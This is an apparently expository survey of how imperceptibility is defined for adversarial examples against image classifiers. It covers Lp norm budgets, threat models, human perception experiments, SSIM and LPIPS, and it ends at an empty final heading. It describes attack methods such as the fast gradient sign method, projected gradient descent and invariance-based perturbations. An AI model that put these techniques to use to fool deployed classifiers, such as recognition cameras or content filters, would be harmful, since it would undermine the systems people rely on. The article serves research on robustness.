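# Defining imperceptibility for adversarial examples: norm bounds, indistinguishability and asymptotic stealth

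## Adversarial examples and the norm-bound definition of imperceptibility

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The textbook case involves an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. The classifier labels a photograph correctly, but after an attacker slightly changes the pixel values, it labels the result as something else, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since usually called such alterations imperceptible. Proving or measuring anything about imperceptibility requires a definition, and the usual one limits the distance between the pixel values of the altered picture and those of the original.

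Some definitions of an adversarial example don't require imperceptibility. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the attacker made it by modifying an existing input. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) describes the exact properties of an adversarial example, particularly imperceptibility, as still debated. Imperceptibility depends on the observer, so it is separate from whether an input is adversarial, which depends on who made it and what the model does with it.

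Judging a model's output wrong requires a correct answer to compare it with. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, represent the correct answers as a ground-truth function, which gives every possible input its true label. For photographs, people supply the labels. A benign input is one that reaches the model without an attacker's involvement. Models also get some benign inputs wrong, so an error alone does not show that an attack occurred. When an attacker alters a benign input, Fenaux and Kerschbaum call the result a grounded adversarial example.

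Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Knowledge ranges from complete access to the model and its parameters (white-box) to a limited number of queries or less (black-box). Capabilities cover what the attacker may do to the input, and imperceptibility is a restriction on them. Some restriction is necessary because an attacker with no limits could replace the cat in an image with a dog, and the label "dog" would then be correct.

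### Measuring the size of a change

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a list of d numbers, one per pixel, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Subtracting the original list from the altered one leaves a list of changes v = (v₁, …, v_d). An Lp norm condenses that list into a single number:

‖v‖p = (|v₁|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p)

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, name three widely used Lp distances. L0 counts the coordinates that changed (it is not strictly a norm, though it is often called one). L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L∞, the limit of the Lp formula as p grows, is the largest change to any single coordinate.

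Ann changes the values of a three-pixel picture from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). Her changes are (0, 0.3, −0.4), so L0 is 2, L2 is √(0 + 0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and L∞ is 0.4. Bob changes the same original picture to (0.3, 0.6, 0.8). His changes are (0.1, 0.1, −0.1), so L0 is 3, L2 is √0.03 ≈ 0.17, and L∞ is 0.1. Bob's picture is further from the original than Ann's under L0 but closer under L2 and L∞.

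An L∞ limit bounds the change to each pixel value but lets the attacker change all of them, so the total change can be large in a large picture. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per picture. If each value changes by 0.03, the L∞ norm of the change is 0.03, but the L2 norm is about 1.66. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to this kind of accumulation. A linear model multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves every coordinate by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum changes by ε·m·d, where m is the average size of a weight and d is the number of coordinates. The effect on the sum grows with d, while the L∞ norm stays at ε. Goodfellow et al. conjectured that deep networks are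 close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

### The standard definition and its budgets

Given a benign input x, a distance D and a budget ε, an altered input x′ is a valid adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model gets x′ wrong. That is the form in Carlini and colleagues, and *DASH* (2025), a much later paper on attack methods, still starts from it. With L∞ as the distance, Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, write the adversarial examples around a picture x₀ with true label y₀ as a set:

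A_ε(x₀, y₀) = { x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε and the model's label for x is not y₀ }

If the set is empty, the model is robust at x₀ for that budget. The label y₀ belongs to the original input, x₀. Anyone who uses the definition assumes, without inspecting x, that any image within ε of a cat picture is also a cat picture.

Papers also differ over whether the model must have labelled the original correctly. Carlini and Wagner point out that without this requirement, an attacker who may pick the easiest wrong label doesn't need to change the input at all in 20% of cases against a classifier with 80% accuracy.

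Researchers customarily use an L∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, and 8 for CIFAR-10. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used both in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Fenaux and Kerschbaum explain that the budgets are on different scales, with 0.3 referring to pixel values between 0 and 1, and 8 to values between 0 and 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, the CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, roughly a tenth of the MNIST budget.

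Goodfellow and colleagues, who used 0.25 on MNIST, explain the gap in a footnote. They observe that the digits are essentially binary, ink or no ink, so a classifier ought to cope with large changes to each pixel, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This argument concerns legibility rather than imperceptibility, since a black background pixel raised by 0.3 is a plainly visible grey. The budget also has a ceiling, because with more than 0.5 per pixel an attacker can turn any picture uniformly grey and so fool any classifier. Mądry and colleagues made this point about an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, a figure that can only reflect a weak attack.

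The conventional bound for CIFAR-10 is now 8/255. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack on training data, adopts it from earlier papers and reports that the results look acceptable on visual inspection, although the changes tend to show on light, even backgrounds. Measured robustness depends heavily on the bound. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack at 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 87.3% on unmodified images to 45.8% under attack at 8/255.

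### Why pixel distance stands in for the human eye

Hardly anyone claims that a norm bound accurately represents human perception. Carlini and Wagner state that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity, and later experiments have shown that norms can overstate or understate it. The early argument for L∞ relied on image precision rather than a theory of vision. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that because an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that. Perturbation budgets later grew, to eight times that size for CIFAR-10, and the argument no longer covers them.

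*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) makes a weaker claim, which still stands. It calls imperceptibility "genuinely hard to formalize" but says that a small enough norm is a sufficient condition for it, meaning that for each p from 1 upwards there is some threshold below which no change is visible. This leaves open whether larger changes are visible, and it gives no reason to set the threshold at 8/255.

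Norms also have practical advantages. A program can compute a norm in one pass over the pixels, whereas nobody can efficiently compute the true perceptual distance between two pictures, as *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) acknowledges before proposing an approximation. Norms are also easy to optimise against. The attacker wants the picture within the norm bound that most increases the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes how the loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, this single step gave a simple MNIST classifier an error rate of 99.9%. Projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues favour, takes many smaller steps. After each one, it resets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value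 to the nearest permitted value, a simple correction that would be unavailable if a human judge replaced the norm.

A fixed budget also lets researchers compare results. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives this as one of two uses for limits on perturbations; the other is to reflect practical constraints, such as staying undetected. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, so the bound works as a first test.

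According to Gilmer and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2014 paper, the Lp problem was meant as a toy that would be easy to evaluate, but robustness has proved harder to measure than hoped. Checking that one picture lies within the budget is trivial, but proving that no picture within the budget fools the model is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than reported. Results are also harder to compare when papers use different limits. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared four attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found L∞ budgets of 10/256 and 8/256, a third that the paper did not state, and an L0 limit of 1,024 pixels.

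### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

One problem with the norm bound is that people want it to stand in for three different properties. An altered input is imperceptible side by side if an observer who has it next to the original cannot tell them apart. It is unsuspicious, a weaker condition, if someone who has never seen the original does not notice any tampering. It is meaning-preserving if it still shows what the original showed.

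If an attacker changes the last bit of each pixel in a photograph of a stop sign, the picture still looks the same as the original, raises no suspicion and keeps its meaning. If the attacker crops the photograph slightly, an observer with both pictures can see the difference, but the cropped one looks ordinary on its own. Graffiti across one corner of the sign looks like tampering, but drivers still read "stop". A skilful forgery that replaces the stop sign with a speed limit sign looks unsuspicious but changes the meaning. The last two examples show that neither an unsuspicious appearance nor an unchanged meaning guarantees the other.

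Papers differ in which of these senses they use, and they seldom say which. Pinot and colleagues define imperceptibility by side-by-side comparison. Carlini and colleagues justify the norm bound on the grounds that small changes should not alter the true class. Zhang and Evans want an input that looks no different from "an example from the natural distribution", which could mean either indistinguishable side by side or unsuspicious. The same bound, ε, is used for all of these senses, but a value that suits one can be far too large or too small for another. On MNIST, an ε of 0.3 generally leaves the digit readable, but the change is visible in any side-by-side comparison with the original.

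### Five situations an attacker can be in

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are free to submit, and the same three senses reappear there as constraints. They distinguish five situations:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives a random input from the data and may make only changes that a human cannot detect. Carlini and Wagner managed this in the laboratory: they made the Inception v3 classifier mislabel ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a deployed system where an attacker would need it and found no compelling case.
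- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker again receives an input, and may alter it in any way that leaves the content recognisable. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop or re-film the picture to get past a copyright filter, and the viewers will put up with it.
- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may produce anything that looks real to a human. People on a banned list can disguise their faces to get past a recognition camera, provided that the guards notice nothing odd.
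- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may produce anything that carries a certain payload. A spam e-mail can look as strange as it likes if it still delivers the advertisement.
- *Unconstrained input.* The attacker may produce anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Only the two perturbation situations have an original to measure from. A spammer who composes an image from scratch has no x, so there is no distance from x to x′ for the norm to bound. Gilmer and colleagues consider indistinguishable perturbation the closest match for the norm bound, but argue that real attackers seldom face that restriction.

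### Comparing whole populations of inputs

A defender usually has no original either, only a stream of inputs that may include hostile ones. The question is then whether the attacker's inputs as a group differ from benign inputs as a group. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any procedure for making adversarial examples that doesn't depend on the defender's model defines a distribution over inputs, which the defender can sample from and train against. Even perturbations with a small norm can make the two groups easy to tell apart. For example, if an attacker's software always sets the last bit of every pixel to zero, no pixel changes by more than 1/255, but a program that reads the last bits will identify nearly every such picture.

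Statisticians have two standard measures for differences of this sort, and both can be explained with coins. Suppose one coin is fair and another is bent so that it lands heads 60% of the time. An observer sees a single toss of one of them and has to say whether it was the bent one. The total variation distance between the coins is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is ½(|0.6 − 0.5| + |0.4 − 0.5|) = 0.1. The observer's best rule is to say "bent" on heads. That rule flags the bent coin 60% of the time and the fair coin 50% of the time, a gap of 0.1, and no other rule for a single toss achieves a wider gap. Total variation distance ranges from 0, where every rule is useless, to 1, where some rule is always right.

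KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is an average log-likelihood ratio. For each outcome, the ratio is its probability under one coin divided by its probability under the other, and the average weights the logarithms by the probabilities under the first coin. From fair to bent this gives 0.5·ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204. The order matters slightly, since from bent to fair the answer is 0.0201. KL divergence is harder to interpret than total variation, but it adds up over independent observations, so ten tosses give 0.204. It also limits how well anyone can tell the coins apart, because total variation distance is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. For ten tosses that bound is 0.32, and the best rule, saying "bent" on six heads or more, achieves 0.26.

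Total variation distance and KL divergence can differ greatly. For one toss, the total variation distance between a fair coin and a two-headed coin is 0.5, but the KL divergence from fair to two-headed is infinite because a single tail rules out the two-headed coin.

Pinot and colleagues connect total variation to the norm bound. Suppose a classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel before it labels a picture, so the same picture can get different labels on different runs. If two pictures are an L2 distance α apart, the total variation distance between their label distributions is at most 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When α and σ are both 0.5, this bound is 0.38, so an observer who sees one label and guesses which of the two pictures went in has an advantage of at most 0.38.

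## Where pixel norms and human perception disagree

A norm bound D(x, x′) ≤ ε can fail as a definition of similarity by excluding pictures x′ that look the same as the original x, or by admitting pictures that look different. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) describe the first failure as a bound that is not necessary for perceptual similarity and the second as a bound that is not sufficient. If the bound is not necessary, a defender who relies on it leaves some convincing attacks uncovered. If it is not sufficient, the defender trains a model to keep its answer on pictures that people would label differently.

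### Similar pictures that lie far apart

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for photograph classifiers, has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes each value by 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2. This is the largest L2 norm possible under an L∞ bound of 8/255.

Suppose a picture consists of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, with values that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value by 0.2, but a viewer sees the same stripes. The L2 norm of the change is 77.6, more than six times the maximum of 12.2 above, and the L∞ norm is 0.2, or 51/255. Few photographs have texture this fine, but a one-pixel shift still produces an L2 norm above 12.2 whenever the root-mean-square difference between neighbouring values exceeds 8/255. A single sharp edge between black and white is enough to bring the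 L∞ norm to 1.

Sharif and colleagues measured two real cases in which Logan Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and shifted small CIFAR-10 photographs until a classifier mistook a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture had changed. The L2 norm of the change was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ norm was at least 0.87 out of 1. People still see a dog and a horse, though someone with the original at hand might notice the tilt. These two pictures are similar to the originals in that they keep their meaning and look ordinary, whereas the shifted stripes would pass even a side-by-side comparison. Defences built for norm-bounded attacks fail against these transformations.

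### Different pictures that lie close together

To show that a small norm is also insufficient, Sharif and colleagues looked for pictures that are close to an original in norm but that people take for something else. They showed the original to one group of people and the altered version to another, and asked both groups what was in the picture. They asked this instead of how similar the pictures were, because two pictures can be similar in many ways, such as both containing the colour blue. If the groups disagree, the pictures are certainly dissimilar, and if they agree, the pictures are probably similar.

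The researchers recruited 399 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each participant labelled 25 thumbnails, choosing from ten labels, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw unaltered pictures. A second saw standard adversarial examples, which fool a network but are not designed to fool people. A third saw pictures with changes of about the same norm, made to mislead people as well as the network. The attacks targeted the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, which were among the most resistant then known.

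For the L0 study, a member of the team altered 75 handwritten digits in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. These edits changed an average of 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35 out of 784, while the automatic attack in the second group changed 4.90%. For L2 and L∞, the team used an algorithm that holds the norm fixed while it raises or lowers the image's structural similarity (defined below) to the original. The table shows how often participants gave the correct label.

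| Norm and data | Size of the change | Participants | Unaltered pictures | Standard attack | Attack aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The hand-edited digits are the clearest case. Participants were nearly always wrong about them, yet their average confidence was 4.19, so they were seeing a different digit rather than guessing at an unclear one. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, confidence fell from above 4 to about 3, which suggests that the attack degraded the images more than it made them look like something else.

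This study's CIFAR-10 budgets are large. Its L∞ budget of 0.1 is more than three times the now conventional 8/255, and its L2 budget is 6, whereas changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of only about 1.7. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they found no accepted limit in the literature. They acknowledge that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people, though these might also stop attacks from succeeding. They show that the norm alone doesn't guarantee similarity, so if an attack within the budget looks harmless, something other than the norm is responsible. They don't claim that earlier adversarial examples were visible.

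### The point at which people notice a change

People notice a change to a picture well before they would name its subject differently. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) makes this objection to the study by Sharif and colleagues, which therefore tests whether a picture keeps its meaning rather than whether a change is visible. Sen, Zhu and colleagues measured the just noticeable difference, the point at which an average viewer begins to see any change.

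The experiment used three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299 × 299 pixels, with ten patterns of change for each. Two patterns altered a single red value. Others altered 288 values in various arrangements, a central square, or the whole picture, and the last two came from the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the change one step at a time and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, which they could view again to compare. The researchers enrolled 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks.

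If a distance matches human perception, viewers should begin to notice changes at the same distance from the original, whatever the pattern. Sen and colleagues found a way to test this for every Lp norm at once. When a pattern changes s values by an amount a each, the Lp norm of the change is a·s^(1/p), so for any p, two patterns with the same s have equal norms only if they have equal a. On the cat, the median participant noticed a change to 288 scattered red values when a reached 62 on the 0-to-255 scale, but noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. On the panda, the thresholds were 57.5 for 288 scattered red values and 31 for all three colour values of 96 scattered pixels. Since all four patterns change 288 values, no choice of p can account for these differences.

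In the panda image, participants noticed a change to the central square at a median a of 6, but a change to the entire picture only at 9.5. The change to the entire picture was harder to notice even though, for any given a, it is at least as large under every norm, since it covers almost nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the border of the square showed up against the black and white fur.

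A second paper on the same experiment, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, by Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In a type I error, the bound excludes a picture that people cannot tell from the original. On the cat photograph, participants did not notice a change to a small central box until each value had changed by 35, but the Inception V3 classifier switched its answer to "lynx" at 20. Changes between 20 and 35 therefore fool the model without attracting attention, but a defender with an L∞ budget of 8 never considers them. In a type II error, the bound admits a picture that people can tell from the original. When the researchers altered the panda with the fast gradient sign method, participants noticed at an L∞ norm of 4, half the usual budget. Raising the budget would reduce type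 I errors but increase type II errors.

The experiment also covered three alternatives to pixel norms. Earth mover's distance treats each picture as a histogram of pixel values and computes the least work that would turn one histogram into the other. The second alternative was structural similarity. The third compared the two pictures' activations (the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer) in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. To score each distance, Sen and colleagues divided its largest value at the just noticeable difference by its smallest, across all ten patterns. A perfect distance would score 1. These are the ranges over the three photographs, based on the median participant among those who noticed a change:

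| Distance | Largest value divided by smallest |
|---|---|
| L1 | 46,460 to 499,559 |
| L2 | 90 to 143 |
| L3 | 11 to 18 |
| L∞ | 14 to 14.3 |
| Earth mover's distance | 42,919 to 68,457 |
| 1 − structural similarity | 11,786 to 56,933 |
| Last hidden layer, L2 | 381 to 683 |

The single-value patterns are probably much of the reason these ratios are so large. A single value could change by at most 128, which is tiny under most of the distances, and participants gave up without noticing anything in about half of those trials. But the mismatch remains when these patterns are excluded. On the macaw picture, the median participant noticed a change at an L2 norm of 1,049 for projected gradient descent and 4,402 for a uniform change to the whole picture.

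The L3 norm, which attack papers rarely use, also had the smallest spread in the 2019 paper, so the measures designed for human vision did worse than a plain norm. Three photographs and ten patterns are weak evidence for L3, but they are enough to show that none of these distances matches perception. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms and had more than 100 citations each. Of those 27, 20% assumed without evidence that norms match perception well, 50% used them because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

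### A changed class and an unchanged answer

If the true label changes within the budget, contrary to what the norm-bound definition assumes, a model can be wrong because its answer stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish two kinds of adversarial example on this basis. Write O(x) for the label that a human judge would give to x, and G(x) for the model's output. An attacker who turns x into x* has made:

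- a *perturbation-based* example if G(x*) differs from G(x) by more than a chosen amount while O(x*) = O(x), and
- an *invariance-based* example if G(x*) = G(x) while O(x*) ≠ O(x).

Perturbation-based adversarial examples occur when a model is too sensitive to irrelevant changes in the input, and invariance-based examples occur when it is not sensitive enough to changes that matter. A model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust to perturbation-based examples but completely vulnerable to invariance-based ones.

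A less extreme model can make both kinds of error. Jacobsen and colleagues use an artificial task in 500 dimensions, in which a classifier has to say which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point is on. Their classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it is still right almost 100% of the time on ordinary test points. An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and enlarge only the ignored coordinates until the point lies on the outer sphere, and the classifier still answers "inner". The attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the coordinates that the classifier reads and enlarge the ignored ones so that the point stays on the outer sphere, and the answer changes to "inner". Someone who tested for only one kind of error would find no errors on one of the spheres.

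The same thing can happen with real data within the usual budget. To alter a handwritten 8, the researchers' program applies small rotations, shifts and changes of size to the training digits with other labels, and picks the result that most closely resembles the 8. It then moves the 8 towards that digit, without using the model under attack. The L0 version copies only some clusters of the differing pixels, 25.9 pixels on average, and the L∞ version changes each pixel by up to 0.3, the customary MNIST budget.

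Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. In 48 of the 100 L0 examples, at least 70% of those who saw the digit agreed on a new label, and in 34 they agreed on the old one. For L∞, the figures were 14 and 74. The paper's headline success rates are higher, at 55% for L0 and 21% for L∞, apparently because they count the most common label even if fewer than 70% agreed on it. For some digits, then, an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows changes that make people see a different digit, though the attack failed in most cases.

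Jacobsen and colleagues also claim that training a model to resist norm-bounded attacks makes it more vulnerable to invariance-based ones, but their evidence is mixed. On the successful L∞ examples, every classifier kept the old label, with one exception on a single picture. The undefended classifier did no better than the others, so these examples show no harm from the defences. The L0 examples give the claim some support. The undefended classifier agreed with people's new label 54% of the time, compared with 38% for one built to resist L0 attacks, but 58% for another robust design. The argument doesn't depend on these figures, because if the true class changes somewhere within the budget, a model that gives one answer throughout the budget must be wrong on one side of the change.

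*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) explains that if every change within ε preserves the true label, invariance-based examples can occur only beyond ε, which separates the two kinds of error. The paper also suggests that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of pictures to the training data, may reduce both. But there may be no ε of a useful size that preserves every label. Jacobsen and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball next to a strawberry. One alteration, with an L2 norm of 24.3, is nearly invisible. Another removes the tennis ball with a norm of only 23.2, so any L2 budget that allows the first change also allows the second.

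### Large changes that the model ignores

An attacker can also far exceed the norm budget and try to keep the model's answer the same. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), Borji reverses both parts of the standard definition and looks for an x′ with D(x, x′) > ε_l and f(x′) = y, where ε_l is a large minimum distance, f is the model and y is the original label. The attack repeatedly adjusts the picture to lower the model's loss on y, and pushes it back out whenever it comes within ε_l of the original.

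On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classifier kept the original label with almost complete confidence up to an L2 distance of 16 from the original image, where the objects looked like coloured noise. Borji had five people label such pictures, with "cannot tell" as an option, and collected 260 judgements. They correctly labelled 85% of the unaltered thumbnails, 88% of those at a distance of 2.5, 63% at 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16. Each figure for the altered pictures comes from only 12 to 23 judgements, so the percentages are imprecise, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The drop begins beyond the L2 distance of about 1.7 that the conventional budget allows.

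Borji's larger comparisons use other networks in place of people. At a distance of 16, a second classifier that had no part in the attack still recognised 48.5% of the pictures, while people recognised 8%, so using it in place of people greatly overestimates human recognition and understates the gap. There are no human data for the ImageNet photographs, but CLIP, a network that matches pictures to written descriptions, fell to 33% on them while the classifier under attack stayed at 100%.

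A classifier trained against small perturbations kept 45% accuracy under a conventional attack but remained completely vulnerable to this one. Whether these pictures count as adversarial examples depends on the correct label for a picture that nobody can recognise. The model still gives the original picture's label, which is right if the label should follow the original picture and wrong, or at least unfounded, if it should follow what the picture now shows.

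### Structural similarity

One response to all this is to keep the form of the definition, D(x, x′) ≤ ε, and replace the norm with a perceptual distance, which aims to follow human judgements of similarity. (Text, tables and graphs need distances of their own.) The structural similarity index, SSIM, is an early measure of this kind that Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004. It was meant for judging how much quality a picture loses in compression. SSIM compares small windows of the two pictures, 7 pixels across in the experiment by Sen and colleagues. For each window, a program computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the pixel values in each picture, and the covariance σ_xx′ between the two, which measures whether their bright and dark pixels fall in the same places. It then multiplies three factors:

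SSIM(x, x′) = [(2μ_x μ_x′ + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_x′² + C₁)] × [(2σ_x σ_x′ + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_x′² + C₂)] × [(σ_xx′ + C₃) / (σ_x σ_x′ + C₃)]

The first factor compares brightness, the second contrast and the third structure. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or nearly uniform. The score for the whole picture is the average over the windows. It is 1 for identical pictures and can fall as low as −1, so 1 − SSIM serves as a distance.

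If an attacker brightens every pixel by 0.1 in a window with a mean of 0.5, the contrast and structure factors remain 1 and the brightness factor is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.25 + 0.36), or about 0.98, so SSIM barely changes. The L∞ norm is 0.1, which is far over the usual budget. The high SSIM score is appropriate here because the window still shows the same thing.

But SSIM does badly on the shifted stripes. After a shift of one pixel, every light stripe lies where a dark one was, so the structure factor is close to −1 and the pictures count as near opposites. Sharif and colleagues found the same weakness with the rotated horse, which scored only 0.36 against its original. They also found that SSIM can give a high score to pictures that clearly differ. When they swapped the faces of Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, the result scored 0.95 against the original, while the original with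 some uniform noise scored 0.87. An SSIM bound loose enough to permit the noise would also permit the face swap. A high SSIM score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity, and the same is true of a small distance under the norms SSIM was supposed to improve on.

Combining measures doesn't automatically solve the problem. An attacker who must satisfy two bounds at once still can't use a picture that one of them wrongly excludes, and an attacker who may satisfy either one can still use a picture that one of them wrongly admits.

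### LPIPS and the neural perceptual threat model

LPIPS, which stands for learned perceptual image patch similarity, relies on a neural network to extract the features that matter. Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018, together with BAPPS, a large collection of human similarity judgements that *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes as highly diverse. The version in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, works as follows:

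1. Feed a picture through an image classifier and record the activations at each layer. A layer's activations form a grid, with a list of numbers, one per channel, at every position.
2. Divide each list by its L2 norm, so that it has length 1.
3. Divide all the numbers from a layer by √(w·h), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, so that layers with large grids don't dominate.
4. Join the results from all the layers into one long list, φ(x).
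5. Repeat for the second picture, and take the L2 distance between the two lists: d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

If the activations at some position are (3, 4) for one picture and (6, 8) for the other, step 2 turns both into (0.6, 0.8), so that position adds nothing to the distance. LPIPS therefore compares only the pattern of activations across channels, not their overall strength. The original LPIPS also gives each channel a weight learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out because Zhang and colleagues had found that the distance works well without them.

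The *neural perceptual threat model* replaces the norm in the standard definition with this distance, so an altered picture x̃ must make the model err and satisfy d(x, x̃) ≤ ε. The bound is a proxy for a threshold on the true perceptual distance, below which people cannot tell two pictures apart. The network that measures the distance may be the model under attack or a separate one.

Optimising against this bound is harder than against a norm, because simply resetting each pixel can't bring a picture back inside it. Laidlaw and colleagues first estimate how small changes in the pixels affect the activations and the model's loss. They then look for the step that raises the loss most without moving φ by more than a set amount. If the picture ends up outside the bound, they bring it back approximately. Their stronger attack replaces the hard limit with a penalty, λ·max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε), which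 is zero inside the bound and grows steadily outside it. The attack maximises the loss minus this penalty and adjusts λ until the picture stays within ε.

To test whether the distance matches perception, the researchers showed people on Mechanical Turk two pictures in turn, each for one second with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and asked whether they were the same or different. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different". Even with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated better than L2 did.

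This seems to conflict with Sen and colleagues' finding that distances inside a network performed poorly, but the studies differed in two ways. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer and included changes to single pixels, whereas LPIPS uses many layers and Laidlaw and colleagues tested whole attacks. The correlation also compares average distance with average visibility for each attack, so it doesn't show that LPIPS predicts whether a viewer will notice the change in a particular picture, which a definition of imperceptibility has to determine.

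In practice, the new distance may help protect against attacks that a defender has not foreseen. In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they train it and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with their LPIPS-bounded attack, then tested the model on five attacks that were not used in training. These were L∞ and L2 attacks, changes to the frequency data that JPEG files store, slight bending of the picture, and recolouring. The results below show accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. "All five" is the share of pictures that the model classified correctly under all five attacks.

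| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Bending | Recolouring | All five | LPIPS-bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| LPIPS | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

The model trained with LPIPS is slightly worse than the L2 model on L2 and JPEG attacks, and its advantage comes from attacks that bend or recolour the image. Pixel norms measure these changes badly because they can change many pixel values a lot while leaving the picture looking much the same. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* attributes the result to LPIPS assigning similar distances to all five attacks when they are about equally visible, so one moderate budget covers them. An L2 or L∞ budget would have to be very large to cover them all.

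On CIFAR-10, LPIPS training reached 27.8% accuracy against the union of four attacks, compared with 1.0% for L∞ training and 4.0% for L2 training. The best model trained on all four attacks reached only 21.4%, though it was more accurate on unaltered pictures (84.0% against 71.6%). But LPIPS training is still far from solving the problem it was designed for. Under the strongest LPIPS-bounded attack, the model classified only 2.4% of ImageNet-100 pictures correctly (last column of the table).

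### Attacks on the distance itself

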